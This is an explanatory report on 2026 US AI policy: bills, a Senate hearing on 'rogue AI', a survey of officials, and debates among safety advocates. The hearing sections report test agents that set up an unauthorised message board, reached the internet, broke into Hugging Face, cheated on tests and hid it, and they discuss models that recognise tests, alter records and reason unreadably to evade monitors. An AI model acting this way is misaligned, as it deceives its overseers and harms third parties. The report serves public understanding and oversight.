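Other people doubted the whole campaign. Neil Chilson, the Federal Trade Commission's chief technologist in Trump's first term, compared AI companies' support for regulation to AT&T's in 1913, which he said had won the company a 70-year monopoly. Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University thought the comparison inexact. He told The National that he wanted compulsory safety tests and wanted companies to pay for the harm their models cause, but he opposed vague agreements to slow down. He blamed the recent incidents on carelessness in products and tests, not on more capable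 AI, so he thought slower progress would not prevent them. That is a strong objection to a general slowdown, though the same carelessness would do more harm with a more capable model.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill on September 23. According to the press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had set safety rules. The department would watch for dangerous abilities, supervise their removal, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

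The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", or that is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The first criterion is vague because it does not specify which humans. Some existing models might already qualify if the standard is beating an average person at most mental tasks, which is much less remarkable than beating the best expert at each. The second criterion is closer to what the sponsors fear, but a regulator would have to judge whether a system had this capability without being able to test it directly.

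The day before the bill came out, Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence," as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported. He used the word in his administration's broad sense, while the bill would ban only a kind of AI that nobody was known to have built.

China was the main objection in Congress too. At a Politico conference that month, Republican representative Brett Guthrie said the US shouldn't limit its own companies and expect China to follow. Casar answered that Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American ones, so an American pause would slow China as well. He also wanted a treaty that each country could verify, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*.

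The answer is reasonable but incomplete. Copying can help a company catch up, but a company that has nearly caught up needs it less, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 already rivalled the best American models. Casar's case therefore depends more on the treaty than on the pause. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos from satellites. Large data centres are also hard to hide, but inspectors would need to know what the computers inside were doing.

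Casar cited a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, in which about 70 per cent of Americans supported an immediate ban on superintelligence. But people can support a ban without caring much about it. Mowshowitz quoted figures from the pollster David Shor in which AI ranked only 22nd among 39 issues in importance to voters, even after a sharp rise in September. A member of Congress could not safely ignore the 21 issues that ranked higher unless most voters already agreed about them.

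### Hawley's investigation of OpenAI

Senator Josh Hawley wrote to Sam Altman on September 9, the day after Coxon resigned, to open an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. He asked 16 questions, demanded documents, and set a deadline of October 1. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* quoted Hawley telling Altman that more experts were warning of "existential risks", and that three Anthropic researchers had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

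Researchers' estimates had gone from social media into an official letter within about a day. But Hawley's main complaint was about OpenAI's conduct, which he called reckless. The company's own report showed that in late May staff had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet, but had not understood what this meant. OpenAI resumed the tests in July, and the agents soon rebuilt their message board.

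Casar had questioned OpenAI first, but Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee and belonged to the president's party. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* argued that his involvement made the pressure bipartisan, which American AI legislation has usually needed. Some on his own side were more skeptical, and The Blaze's *As AI panic spreads, Josh Hawley launches federal investigation* (2026) asked how much of the danger was real and how much was manufactured.

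### The hearing of September 30

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on "rogue AI" on Wednesday, September 30, 2026, the day after company heads signed the accord at the White House. Hawley said Altman had declined to attend. OpenAI replied that it had received the invitation only the Friday before and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

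Three of the five witnesses study dangerous behaviour in AI. Chris Painter is president of METR, which had investigated the attack. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. The other two witnesses were Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, and Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a company that protects industrial machinery from hackers.

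Painter could describe a real case of AI escaping control, which witnesses in 2023 had to ask senators to imagine. He said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents to test their hacking skills, and roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that Painter explained the break-in as an offshoot of a larger effort to cheat on the tests, which the agents spent days trying to hide.

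Painter also explained that agents work too fast and produce too much for anyone to supervise them in detail, so companies use other AI systems to monitor them. He asked the companies and the government to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work, and when agents misbehave.

Hobbhahn was most worried about losing the ability to read a model's reasoning. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and investigators can look for signs of deception in this text, known as a chain of thought. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far away AI was from communicating in a form that humans could no longer understand. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. Researchers had already found an OpenAI model whose reasoning was not entirely in English or fully intelligible. He said someone could train a second model to translate,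 but that this would be a "brittle" solution, presumably because people would have to trust the second model.

In his spoken statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), Kokotajlo argued that a reassuring test result would soon mean little, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and are getting good enough at hacking to alter the records of what they did. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had apparently scored reasonably well on tests of whether they behaved as intended. He gave even odds that companies would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. People would then be like the board of a company whose employees were all AIs, depending on those AIs to explain what was going on.

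The witnesses proposed several remedies:

- **Evaluators inside the companies.** Hobbhahn wanted a law giving qualified outsiders the same access as employees throughout a model's development, and requiring companies to keep its reasoning readable.
- **Disclosure.** Kokotajlo wanted companies to disclose their incident logs and how they divide their computing power. He said OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents, and for only six days on its premises.
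- **Less computing power for AI research.** By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half their computing power on AI research and development. Kokotajlo suggested lowering this to something like 10 per cent, a fivefold cut, and using the rest to serve customers and study safety.
- **Liability.** Ohm wanted developers to pay for deaths, serious injuries and damage to critical infrastructure even if they had been careful, a rule known as strict liability.

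In 2024 Kokotajlo and Dean Ball had asked mainly for disclosure. Kokotajlo now wanted the government to redirect the companies' most valuable resource. He suggested judging whether this was regulatory capture or an empty gesture by checking whether progress towards automated research slowed at OpenAI and Anthropic. This test would reveal an empty gesture, provided companies could not relabel research as something else. It would be less reliable for detecting capture, because a slowdown that bound every company might benefit the leading ones.

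Hawley cared most about liability. LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he was unsure AI would lead to extinction but was deeply concerned about attacks by AI agents. He refused to let AI companies write their own rules or to exempt them from competition law, though they might need an exemption to agree on a slowdown. His preferred remedy had hardly changed since May 2023, when he proposed letting injured people sue. The researchers gave him a better reason to support that remedy but did not persuade him to support the one they wanted.

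His bill also seemed milder than his speech. "If you break it, you pay for it" describes strict liability, but Roll Call reported that the bill would hold companies liable for reckless design. A victim would normally have to show that the company knew of a serious danger and ignored it. That might be possible in OpenAI's case because of its own report, but it would be much harder against a company that had not looked for the danger.

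### Senators and a witness who were less worried

Gaudette said AI was not necessarily inventing new ways to attack industrial machinery but was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry". In Monterrey, Mexico, an AI system had led an attacker towards the controls of a water utility and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default password. On this evidence, ordinary precautions still stop some AI attacks, and small utilities may need money for security staff more urgently than theories about superintelligence.

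Most Republicans on the panel stayed close to the president's position. Rick Scott of Florida said that China's Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Joni Ernst of Iowa said that if America paused, "we're not going to see China pause". Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, felt torn between the dangers of AI and the danger of falling behind.

Gallego challenged the assumption they shared. He asked why China's government, which tightly restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue agents run wild. His argument is good evidence that Beijing would want to control such agents, but not that it could. If Hobbhahn was right that nobody has a reliable way to monitor models whose reasoning is unreadable, Chinese officials would not have one either. That may give both governments a reason to cooperate.

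Observers of the hearing differed on how much the senators agreed. An online commentator known as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, was delighted that, as he saw it, every senator wanted stricter liability and new laws. He recalled one asking whether to make recursive self-improvement illegal. Roll Call described a clear party divide, with Democrats seeking compulsory safety standards and Hawley at odds with most Republicans. Both may be right about what they noticed, since Ernst wanted stronger safeguards as well as faster innovation. But senators can agree that something should be done without a majority supporting any particular bill. Akshaya Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reported that the hearing ended with no agreement on what to do next.

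### The bills

By then members had proposed at least six ways to deal with dangerous AI.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main effect | Stage reached in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model | Proposed in July |
| Security audit bill | Six House members from both parties | Auditors accredited by the Commerce Department would examine the most powerful models | Proposed in July |
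| Testing by the National Security Agency | Mark Warner (D) | Companies would submit the most powerful models before release | Proposed in July |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | A ban, a pause and a new department | Introduced in September |
| Testing by the Energy Department | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | A federal programme would assess risks such as loss of control | Blumenthal urged support in September |
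| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (R), Chris Murphy (D) | Civil and criminal penalties for hacking by AI agents | Sponsors announced plans by October 1 |

Congress had passed none of them by early December. Any that have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to what a researcher had asked for. In 2023 Stuart Russell told the Senate that any system that broke into other computers or copied itself should shut down automatically. The bill would instead let officials decide. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) explained that they could act in a "loss-of-control scenario", when a model does something risky that its developer did not intend. In *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*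 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu noted that a person who did what OpenAI's agents had done would have committed a felony. Ohm had pointed out that criminal law is hard to use here because many hacking offences require proof of intent. An order to shut down a model would avoid that problem.

But officials can only use a kill switch against behaviour they know about. The first entry on the agents' message board dates from May 12, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until July 20. A kill switch would have been useless for most of those ten weeks unless the law also required companies to look for such behaviour and report it quickly. It would also do little against a model that anyone can download, because there would be no single company to receive the order.

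### A survey of current and former officials

Members of Congress who speak at hearings may not be typical of policymakers. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed a group that is usually harder to reach. The researchers work at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and the Forecasting Research Institute. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Pro-Human Assembly, supported the survey.

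The think tank sent 350 invitations through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered $150 for completing the survey. Of the 111 people who completed it, 87 per cent were current or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service. They had worked at the Pentagon, the State Department, the White House, the intelligence agencies and elsewhere.

About 87 per cent of respondents put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 10 per cent or more. The median estimate was 33 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent. Only 26 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than ten million people before 2050, and most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 per cent. Their most common fear was that an adversary would misuse AI.

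The wording may explain part of the gap. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say the first question is about AI operating outside human control, which could include agents that escape for a few days. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), describes AI beyond human control "with no way to regain it", which is far worse. It also wrongly states that 33 per cent of respondents expected this to happen, when 33 per cent was the median probability.

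The think tank also announced that 61 per cent of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the most they would accept in return for American leadership in AI. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions, so the figure represents about 34 people, some of whom put the risk in the highest range they would accept.

A sample like this can show that some experienced officials are seriously concerned and how they explain their concern, but not how common it is in the government. People who already worry about AI are more likely to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about it, and 85 per cent of these respondents dealt with AI's risks and opportunities at work. If every non-respondent had put the chance of losing control below 10 per cent, the share putting it higher would fall from 87 per cent of respondents to about 28 per cent of everyone invited. That would still be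 a substantial minority, but the people invited were not a random selection of officials.

Some respondents did not share the researchers' outlook. One complained that leaders had "focused too much on the risk" and so limited innovation. Several said general AI and superintelligence were not useful ideas for policy, and suspected companies of defining the terms to attract investment. Twenty thought general AI would never lead to superintelligence.

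The survey closed on July 15, six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the attack cannot have caused the respondents' concern. However, Mauro notes in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the survey began just after Anthropic announced Mythos. Surveying the same people again would show how much the attack changed their minds.

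## The argument among risk researchers over how to treat officials

Nate Soares of MIRI once had dinner with an elected official and several other people. He urged the others to say what they really thought about AI, but the most anyone dared to say was that future systems might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official was worried that a self-improving superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and thought this could start within three years.

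Soares tells the story in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) because he thinks his colleagues are too timid. Others in the field think researchers ask for too much or are too friendly with AI companies. One critic who knows the field well thinks researchers should not lobby governments at all.

### Asking for a little at a time

Trevor Levin supported making modest requests in a 2024 series of posts, *tlevin's shortform*. He thought people in AI policy relied too much on the idea of an Overton window, the range of proposals that people take seriously at a given time. Campaigners who think this way make radical demands to try to widen that range. Levin argued that a radical demand can also make its supporters and their allies look unreasonable, especially to busy officials who judge a proposal by its credibility and by who else supports it. He thought the more effective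 groups in Washington win small things that are hard to reverse, then ask for more. He said the farm lobby, for example, quietly makes friends with everybody and gets tens of billions of dollars in subsidies every year.

His example from AI was the reporting rule in Biden's 2023 executive order. He expected that once an office was collecting the reports, expanding it would be easier than creating one from scratch. The rule ended when Trump revoked the order, but the government's AI testing body survived. Small gains can therefore last, but perhaps only if the next administration has a use for them.

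Someone with long experience of Washington objected that small victories are rare because Congress now passes few bills, most of them very large. But the same person noted that small proposals become law as additions to bills Congress has to pass, which rather supports Levin's case.

Another writer, Akash, had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers outside the AI-safety world what annoyed them about meetings. None complained that ideas were too radical. The closest complaint was about visitors who did not understand whose approval their idea needed, then got upset that it was moving slowly. Akash concluded that ignorance, rudeness and vague requests do more damage than radical ideas. Levin answered that radical ideas are harder to explain and usually need more complicated procedures. He added that he regularly heard people cite "bombing datacenters", a reference to Yudkowsky's article in TIME,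 as proof that "doomers" want crazy things.

Akash's respondents described meetings they had agreed to hold. An official who finds an idea absurd may never meet its supporters, and so would have no complaints about such meetings.

### Saying all of it

Soares wants people to tell officials what they believe. He argues that listeners treat a claim as fringe if the speaker seems embarrassed by it. He thinks someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone should say so, rather than switch to bioweapons because everyone can agree those are bad. He suspects that many people mistake their own discomfort at saying something strange for evidence that listeners would react badly.

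He suggests telling a senator that they don't have to agree, offering to explain the reasons whenever they are interested, and cooperating in the meantime where their interests overlap. He therefore disagrees with Levin about what to say, not how politely to say it. He also doubts that candour reduces access much.

His main evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* before it came out. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national-security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would yet do so in public, evidently because it still seemed risky to them.

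Soares had also advised the drafters of SB 1047, California's vetoed AI bill, to say openly that AI could kill everyone and to demand rules strong enough to prevent it. One of them, a friend of his, took the veto as proof that he was wrong, because a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares thought the mildness was the problem. Asking for annual reports made little sense to him if the bill's supporters believed everyone might die, and politicians could easily conclude that the real aim was to hold back an ordinary industry. He understates the bill, which asked for much more than reports. He concedes that the veto fits both explanations equally well.

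One commenter, who does not believe that building superintelligence means everyone dies, still agreed that people should state their own view without shame. Another objected to Soares's advice to speak as if the danger were obvious, because listeners who do not find it obvious may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and will be less likely to state their objections. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners believe, and said he did not want anyone to pretend.

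Alfour, who devised a campaign for the advocacy group ControlAI, reports a similar experience in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026). Policy experts had warned that politicians would not listen to arguments about extinction or binding regulation. ControlAI ignored them and briefed more than 150 British politicians, and the House of Lords held two debates on the subject in January. One critic doubted in the replies that 35 signatures from members of Parliament showed the approach was working better than others. Politicians risk little by signing a statement, but the signatures are still hard to reconcile with the experts' warning.

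### Naming names

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a treaty to pause frontier AI. She is angry mostly at people in her own field who work for AI companies or excuse them. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026), an interview with Shapira, she called Joe Carlsmith, who had recently joined Anthropic, a sellout. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she said. She also criticized Dean Ball, Yudkowsky, Open Philanthropy and Shapira himself. She called what Mowshowitz does "the definition of regulatory capture", presumably meaning that the industry has won him over.

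She thinks the two sides want different things. In her view, safety staff at Anthropic want to reach a world of very powerful AI safely, without asking who would control it, and she calls this a coup against everyone on Earth. She wants elected governments to decide, and would stop development first and discuss restarting it later. She also suspects that people with shares in Anthropic or OpenAI hope their company wins.

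Shapira, who belongs to PauseAI US, objected to her psychoanalysing people and asked whether she was ruining relationships for little benefit. He had reason to ask. Jacob Coxon's account of what Anthropic's staff believed was convincing partly because Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed with it. If everyone who took the danger seriously had refused to work at Anthropic, nobody inside could have confirmed Coxon's account.

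Yet Akash argued in *Akash's shortform* that the field criticizes AI companies too little in public, because many of its members hope to work for one. Critics like Elmore, who clearly does not want a job at Anthropic, are valuable partly for this reason.

In *The White House AI Action Plan* (Brakel 2025), Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute made a similar complaint without the insults. He told an audience of AI researchers that OpenAI was lobbying loudly in Washington for a tax credit for training heating and ventilation engineers, and contrasted such requests with the massive risks companies discuss on podcasts. He thought firms that answer to shareholders had little choice, but he wanted researchers to be quicker to call out hypocrisy. His complaint is easier to check than a claim about Carlsmith's motives, because anyone can compare a company's lobbying with its public warnings.

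Elmore is friendlier towards politicians. She moved to Washington to be near them, and PauseAI US now concentrates on helping voters talk to their representatives. She supported the government's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, which she described as a "partial pause". The day after the order, she recalled in *Overton window shift amnesia* that AI-safety experts in Berkeley had told her three years earlier that a pause was all but impossible and that extinction was too "weird" a subject for a mass movement. Since then, Mitt Romney, the former Republican presidential candidate, had called the risk of extinction from AI the country's most urgent priority.

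The order was short-lived and aimed at hackers, but the Berkeley experts had still underestimated what politicians would be willing to say.

### The charge that warnings backfire

Levin, Soares and Elmore all assume that it helps to warn officials. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argued that such warnings have mostly sped up AI, because people who heard that superintelligence would be supremely powerful often decided to build it. Peter Thiel met DeepMind's founder at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute and became the company's first investor. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety and helped found OpenAI months later. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

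Landau-Taylor expected governments to do the same. When the United States becomes convinced that a technology is powerful, he wrote, it funds the technology's development for military use. He also saw no benefit in delay, which helps only if society will handle AI better later, because he thought American institutions were getting worse. He argued that someone worried about AI would do more good by improving government, universities and companies in general.

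In 2013 he had raised the danger of an arms race with two leaders of the movement, one of whom was then the head of MIRI. He says that both admitted their campaign might make things worse, and that neither argued the benefits would outweigh the harm.

Several readers replied that the point of delay is to give technical research more time, and research accumulates even while governments decline to impose a delay. Others said that most policy groups were asking for transparency and safety research, not a pause. In another discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a reader argued that dangerous AI would probably cause smaller disasters first, and that slower development would leave more time to learn from them. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 was a warning of roughly this kind.

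His account of how the companies began is the strongest part of the essay. His prediction about government was half right. By late 2026 the Pentagon was embracing AI, but the Commerce Department had restricted it, and private companies still did the research.

His confident claim that nobody had a good reason to expect superintelligence soon has held up worst. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #189* that OpenAI released solutions in October 2026 to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using about three hours of computing per problem.

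### Answering attacks

David Sacks described Humans First, an AI-safety group, as a front for effective altruists trying to turn conservatives against the AI industry. The people he was describing included Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, conservative and effective altruist who belongs to the group. Miller was angry and urged effective altruists to fight back harder when senior officials smeared them.

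Others thought a counterattack would achieve little. One replied that people who look for hidden motives will always find some, and that effective altruists should explain how much they disagree with one another. Some of them want to pause AI, while others work at the companies building it. Another argued that the best defence comes from fair-minded outsiders such as Dean Ball, who had just defended effective altruists. On this view, effective altruists should behave decently even when their opponents don't, so that outsiders will be willing to speak up for them.

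Miller was right that some attacks need an answer, since officials and voters may believe a false claim if nobody corrects it. But Sacks gains if the discussion shifts from AI to effective altruism. Mowshowitz thought the personal attacks that followed the resignations of September 2026 were meant to cause this shift and to turn AI safety into a partisan cause. A reply that corrects the facts and then returns to AI would give the attackers less of what they want.

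### Norms and who broke them

On April 10, 2026, someone from outside the policy world threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk from AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that people who follow AI closely quickly condemned the violence, but many others online seemed thrilled.

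Milder norms, such as restating an opponent's view fairly before attacking it, are harder to keep. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* lists six claims by its opponents that it disputes, and thanks them for taking part in several debates. Landau-Taylor, by contrast, wrote that people worried about algorithmic bias really want to censor chatbots, a description few of them would accept. Elmore's talk of a coup has the same fault, as does Sacks's 2025 reply to Jack Clark, which did not address anything Clark had asked for.

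Mowshowitz tried to judge proposals apart from rhetoric when he reviewed Trump's AI Action Plan, though Oliver Habryka persuaded him that he had said too little about the rhetoric. Elmore's rule about Anthropic employees breaks this norm because it discredits their proposals before anyone has read them. House Speaker Mike Johnson also broke it when he suggested that fears about AI were a Chinese psychological operation.

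Disclosing funding is easier. Levin's profile says that he helps allocate Open Philanthropy's money for AI governance, so readers can consider that when he recommends the moderate approach many of its grantees take. Others have been less open, as RAND was about its drafts for Biden's order. Sacks complained about his opponents' donors while facing questions about his own investments. Organizations can also use demands for disclosure as a weapon, as OpenAI did when it subpoenaed small nonprofits.

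Some people try to separate forecasts from policy requests so that an official can accept one without the other, as Ball and Kokotajlo did in their transparency proposals. Yudkowsky's article in TIME combined the two, and many readers remembered only what it said about data centres. Sacks also combined them in August 2025, when he used a disappointing model release to dismiss the case for caution. But Soares's complaint about SB 1047 counts against separating them, because a request that seems too small can make an official doubt the forecast.

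Soares leaves out the names of the officials he dines with to keep their talks private, even though this weakens his evidence. In June 2026 people on both sides of the talks between Anthropic and the administration gave reporters anonymous accounts of them. That October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, described it as similar to a bill called the FRONTIER Act, but weaker. The public benefited from learning about the draft. This suggests a limit to the norm of confidentiality, because confidentiality helps people think aloud and a company that has written a bill is past that stage.

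The leak also tested whether Anthropic would admit an error. Mowshowitz thought the company's first explanations made matters worse because it did not seem to understand what it had done wrong. He thought Amodei's later response was better. *AI 2027* has a good record of admitting error. When its forecast for general AI moved somewhat later, it published the new dates beside the old ones. Sriram Krishnan, who had dismissed the idea of imminent general AI, later helped arrange government tests of frontier models. A public explanation of what had changed his mind, if anything had, would have been useful to both camps.

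### The Curve

The Golden Gate Institute for AI, a think tank, runs The Curve, an invitation-only conference in Berkeley. The first one, in 2024, brought together 220 people, according to the institute's *The Curve 2025* (2025). It was meant to set people who wanted to speed up AI against people who wanted to slow it down. The journalist Casey Newton, whose article appears in OODA Loop's *The Phony Comforts of AI Skepticism*, found it useful but one-sided, and did not think he had heard anyone say AI should go faster.

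The guests became more varied. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* lists Ball and Ben Buchanan, who advised opposing administrations, as well as Kokotajlo, Gary Marcus, Neil Chilson and OpenAI's Jason Kwon. By 2025 there were 350 guests, and the main division was between Washington and San Francisco. In Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Reflections on The Curve* (2025), Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation said the event helped Washington's policy experts see what technologists see. Randi Weingarten, who leads a teachers' union, left with dozens of ideas that she hoped to use in training courses for its members.

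Clark noticed that safety researchers and the hard right had similar fears about AI and might form a coalition. One guest at the conference that year, Joe Allen, worked for Steve Bannon's show *War Room*. Bannon and Bernie Sanders were later both on the programme of the Pro-Human Assembly, though there is no evidence that the earlier conference was connected to this.

Officials' policies also came up, but cautiously. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Bending the Curve*, described a session on the executive branch where everyone was diplomatic while barely concealing the question "what the hell are we doing?" One speaker said that if America lost its lead in AI, it would probably be because it lacked electricity or talent, or had sold away its chip advantage. Mowshowitz thought the administration was working on all three.

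He also described a trade-off between speaking frankly and not angering the White House, and thought Anthropic was handling it badly, sometimes provoking officials and sometimes holding back, with little gain either way. This is a more useful way to frame the argument between Levin and Soares, because it allows that a group could become both franker and less irritating.

The third conference took place on October 2–4, 2026, days after the White House accord. Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve* lists Krishnan, who had left the White House, and Clark among the speakers. For the first time, the whole event defaulted to the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. Pariser (2026), in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, repeats an admission made under this rule by a friend at a major AI company. The friend said that the companies all had a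 plan for controlling their models for the next 14 months, but nobody had a reasonable one after that.

In one debate, both speakers feared that too much regulation would give a government sole control of AI, and that too little might give one company the same power. One wanted Congress to act urgently to slow AI down, while the other preferred to make companies liable for harm and have them insure one another. Pariser doubted that insurance could work fast enough, since legal claims against social media companies took more than 15 years to become a serious threat.

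A panellist elsewhere suggested that companies should have to release a model publicly some months before using it in their own research. The next month Amodei proposed his compulsory wait between generations of models. Outsiders cannot tell whether the first idea led to the second, partly because the Chatham House Rule keeps speakers anonymous.

In *The Curve Bends You*, Mowshowitz complained that some of the more senior guests knew less about the state of AI and repeated old talking points. But he found the people from Washington more optimistic than in 2025, when they had told everyone that things were worse than people realized.

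Guests got to know each other at the conference, but it has not produced a common policy or, as far as anyone has shown, changed a law. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *A Coalition For The Future*, a guest post on the organisers' newsletter, that people needed to carry the conference's cooperative spirit beyond the event, and one group of guests did so in writing.

### The joint statement

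In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. That July, authors from both camps attended a two-day workshop at CSET, the Georgetown research centre. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

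Nicholas Carlini, another computer scientist, drew on conversations there and at The Curve to write a first draft of what they agreed on. The others rewrote it until it represented their views. The result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), appeared on November 12 and contains 11 points.

The first five are about what AI is and will become. Both camps agreed that existing AI was a normal technology. They also agreed that "strong AGI", meaning systems that could do virtually everything people can, would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. They still disagreed about whether that was likely. Most of the other points are about what to do:

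- Companies should disclose their safety measures, let independent auditors test their models, and protect whistleblowers.
- Governments should hire people who can follow what the industry is doing.
- Nobody should give current AI independent control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons.
- Governments should watch for a secret burst of rapid improvement in AI, which could be catastrophic.

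An official who did not know which camp to believe could adopt all of these. That makes the statement more useful to officials than the 2023 extinction statement. It is also better evidence than a list of people who already agree, because Narayanan and Kapoor were known as sceptics. A reader thanked the group for taking away an excuse from people who say that caution can wait because experts disagree.

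The policies are mild, however, and the statement does not mention licences, a pause or a ban. By December 2026, Congress had not enacted the statement's requests for audits and disclosure.

One of its forecasts is also out of date. Both camps expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029, but the mathematical results of 2026 came more than two years before then. The group had promised to develop measures that would show which camp was right, and the speed of progress makes those measures more urgent.

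The authors also did not settle their main dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor included a section on why it is hard to find a "middle ground" with *AI 2027* in a guide published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The joint statement collects the actions that make sense under both views, without proposing a middle ground between them.

In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) made another attempt for RAND. They argued that people can benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives and rival powers stay stable enough to make that possible. Almost anyone could share these aims, but they give an official less to do than the 11 points.

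### What is known about persuading officials

Levin wrote that he did not know of much systematic evidence for or against radical demands, and he asked for studies. He, Akash and Soares mostly offered one another personal experience as evidence, and each chose which examples to give.

Research on expert communities gives some support to the joint statement's approach, since unity is one of the conditions for influence that Belfield took from Cross. But organizers can produce agreement by inviting people who already agree. Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, reported on a British workshop of 13 specialists, including four from regulators, on getting evidence about AI to policymakers. They recommended approaching policymakers early and coordinating what researchers tell them. They found little disagreement, which they suggested was partly because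 few participants were building AI. The workshop was about chatbots that form long relationships with users and did not test whether any message changed an official's mind, so it provides little evidence about how to warn a senator about extinction.

The best evidence on civility in this argument is Akash's informal survey, which suggests that officials mind rudeness and wasted time more than strange ideas. But the survey is about meetings, and someone can be polite in a senator's office and scathing online, as Elmore is. Nobody in the argument offered evidence on whether officials punish a group for what its members post.

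The effect of outside pressure is even harder to separate from the effect of events. Pariser thought the Hugging Face attack had changed opinion inside the companies and among the public, but it happened while researchers of every kind were campaigning. Levin, Soares and Elmore could each point to something in the following months that seemed to prove them right.

A group like ControlAI, which briefs hundreds of politicians, could run a better test. It could randomly assign offices to hear first about either extinction risk or a modest reporting rule, then count how many in each group ask for a second meeting and how many eventually sponsor a bill.
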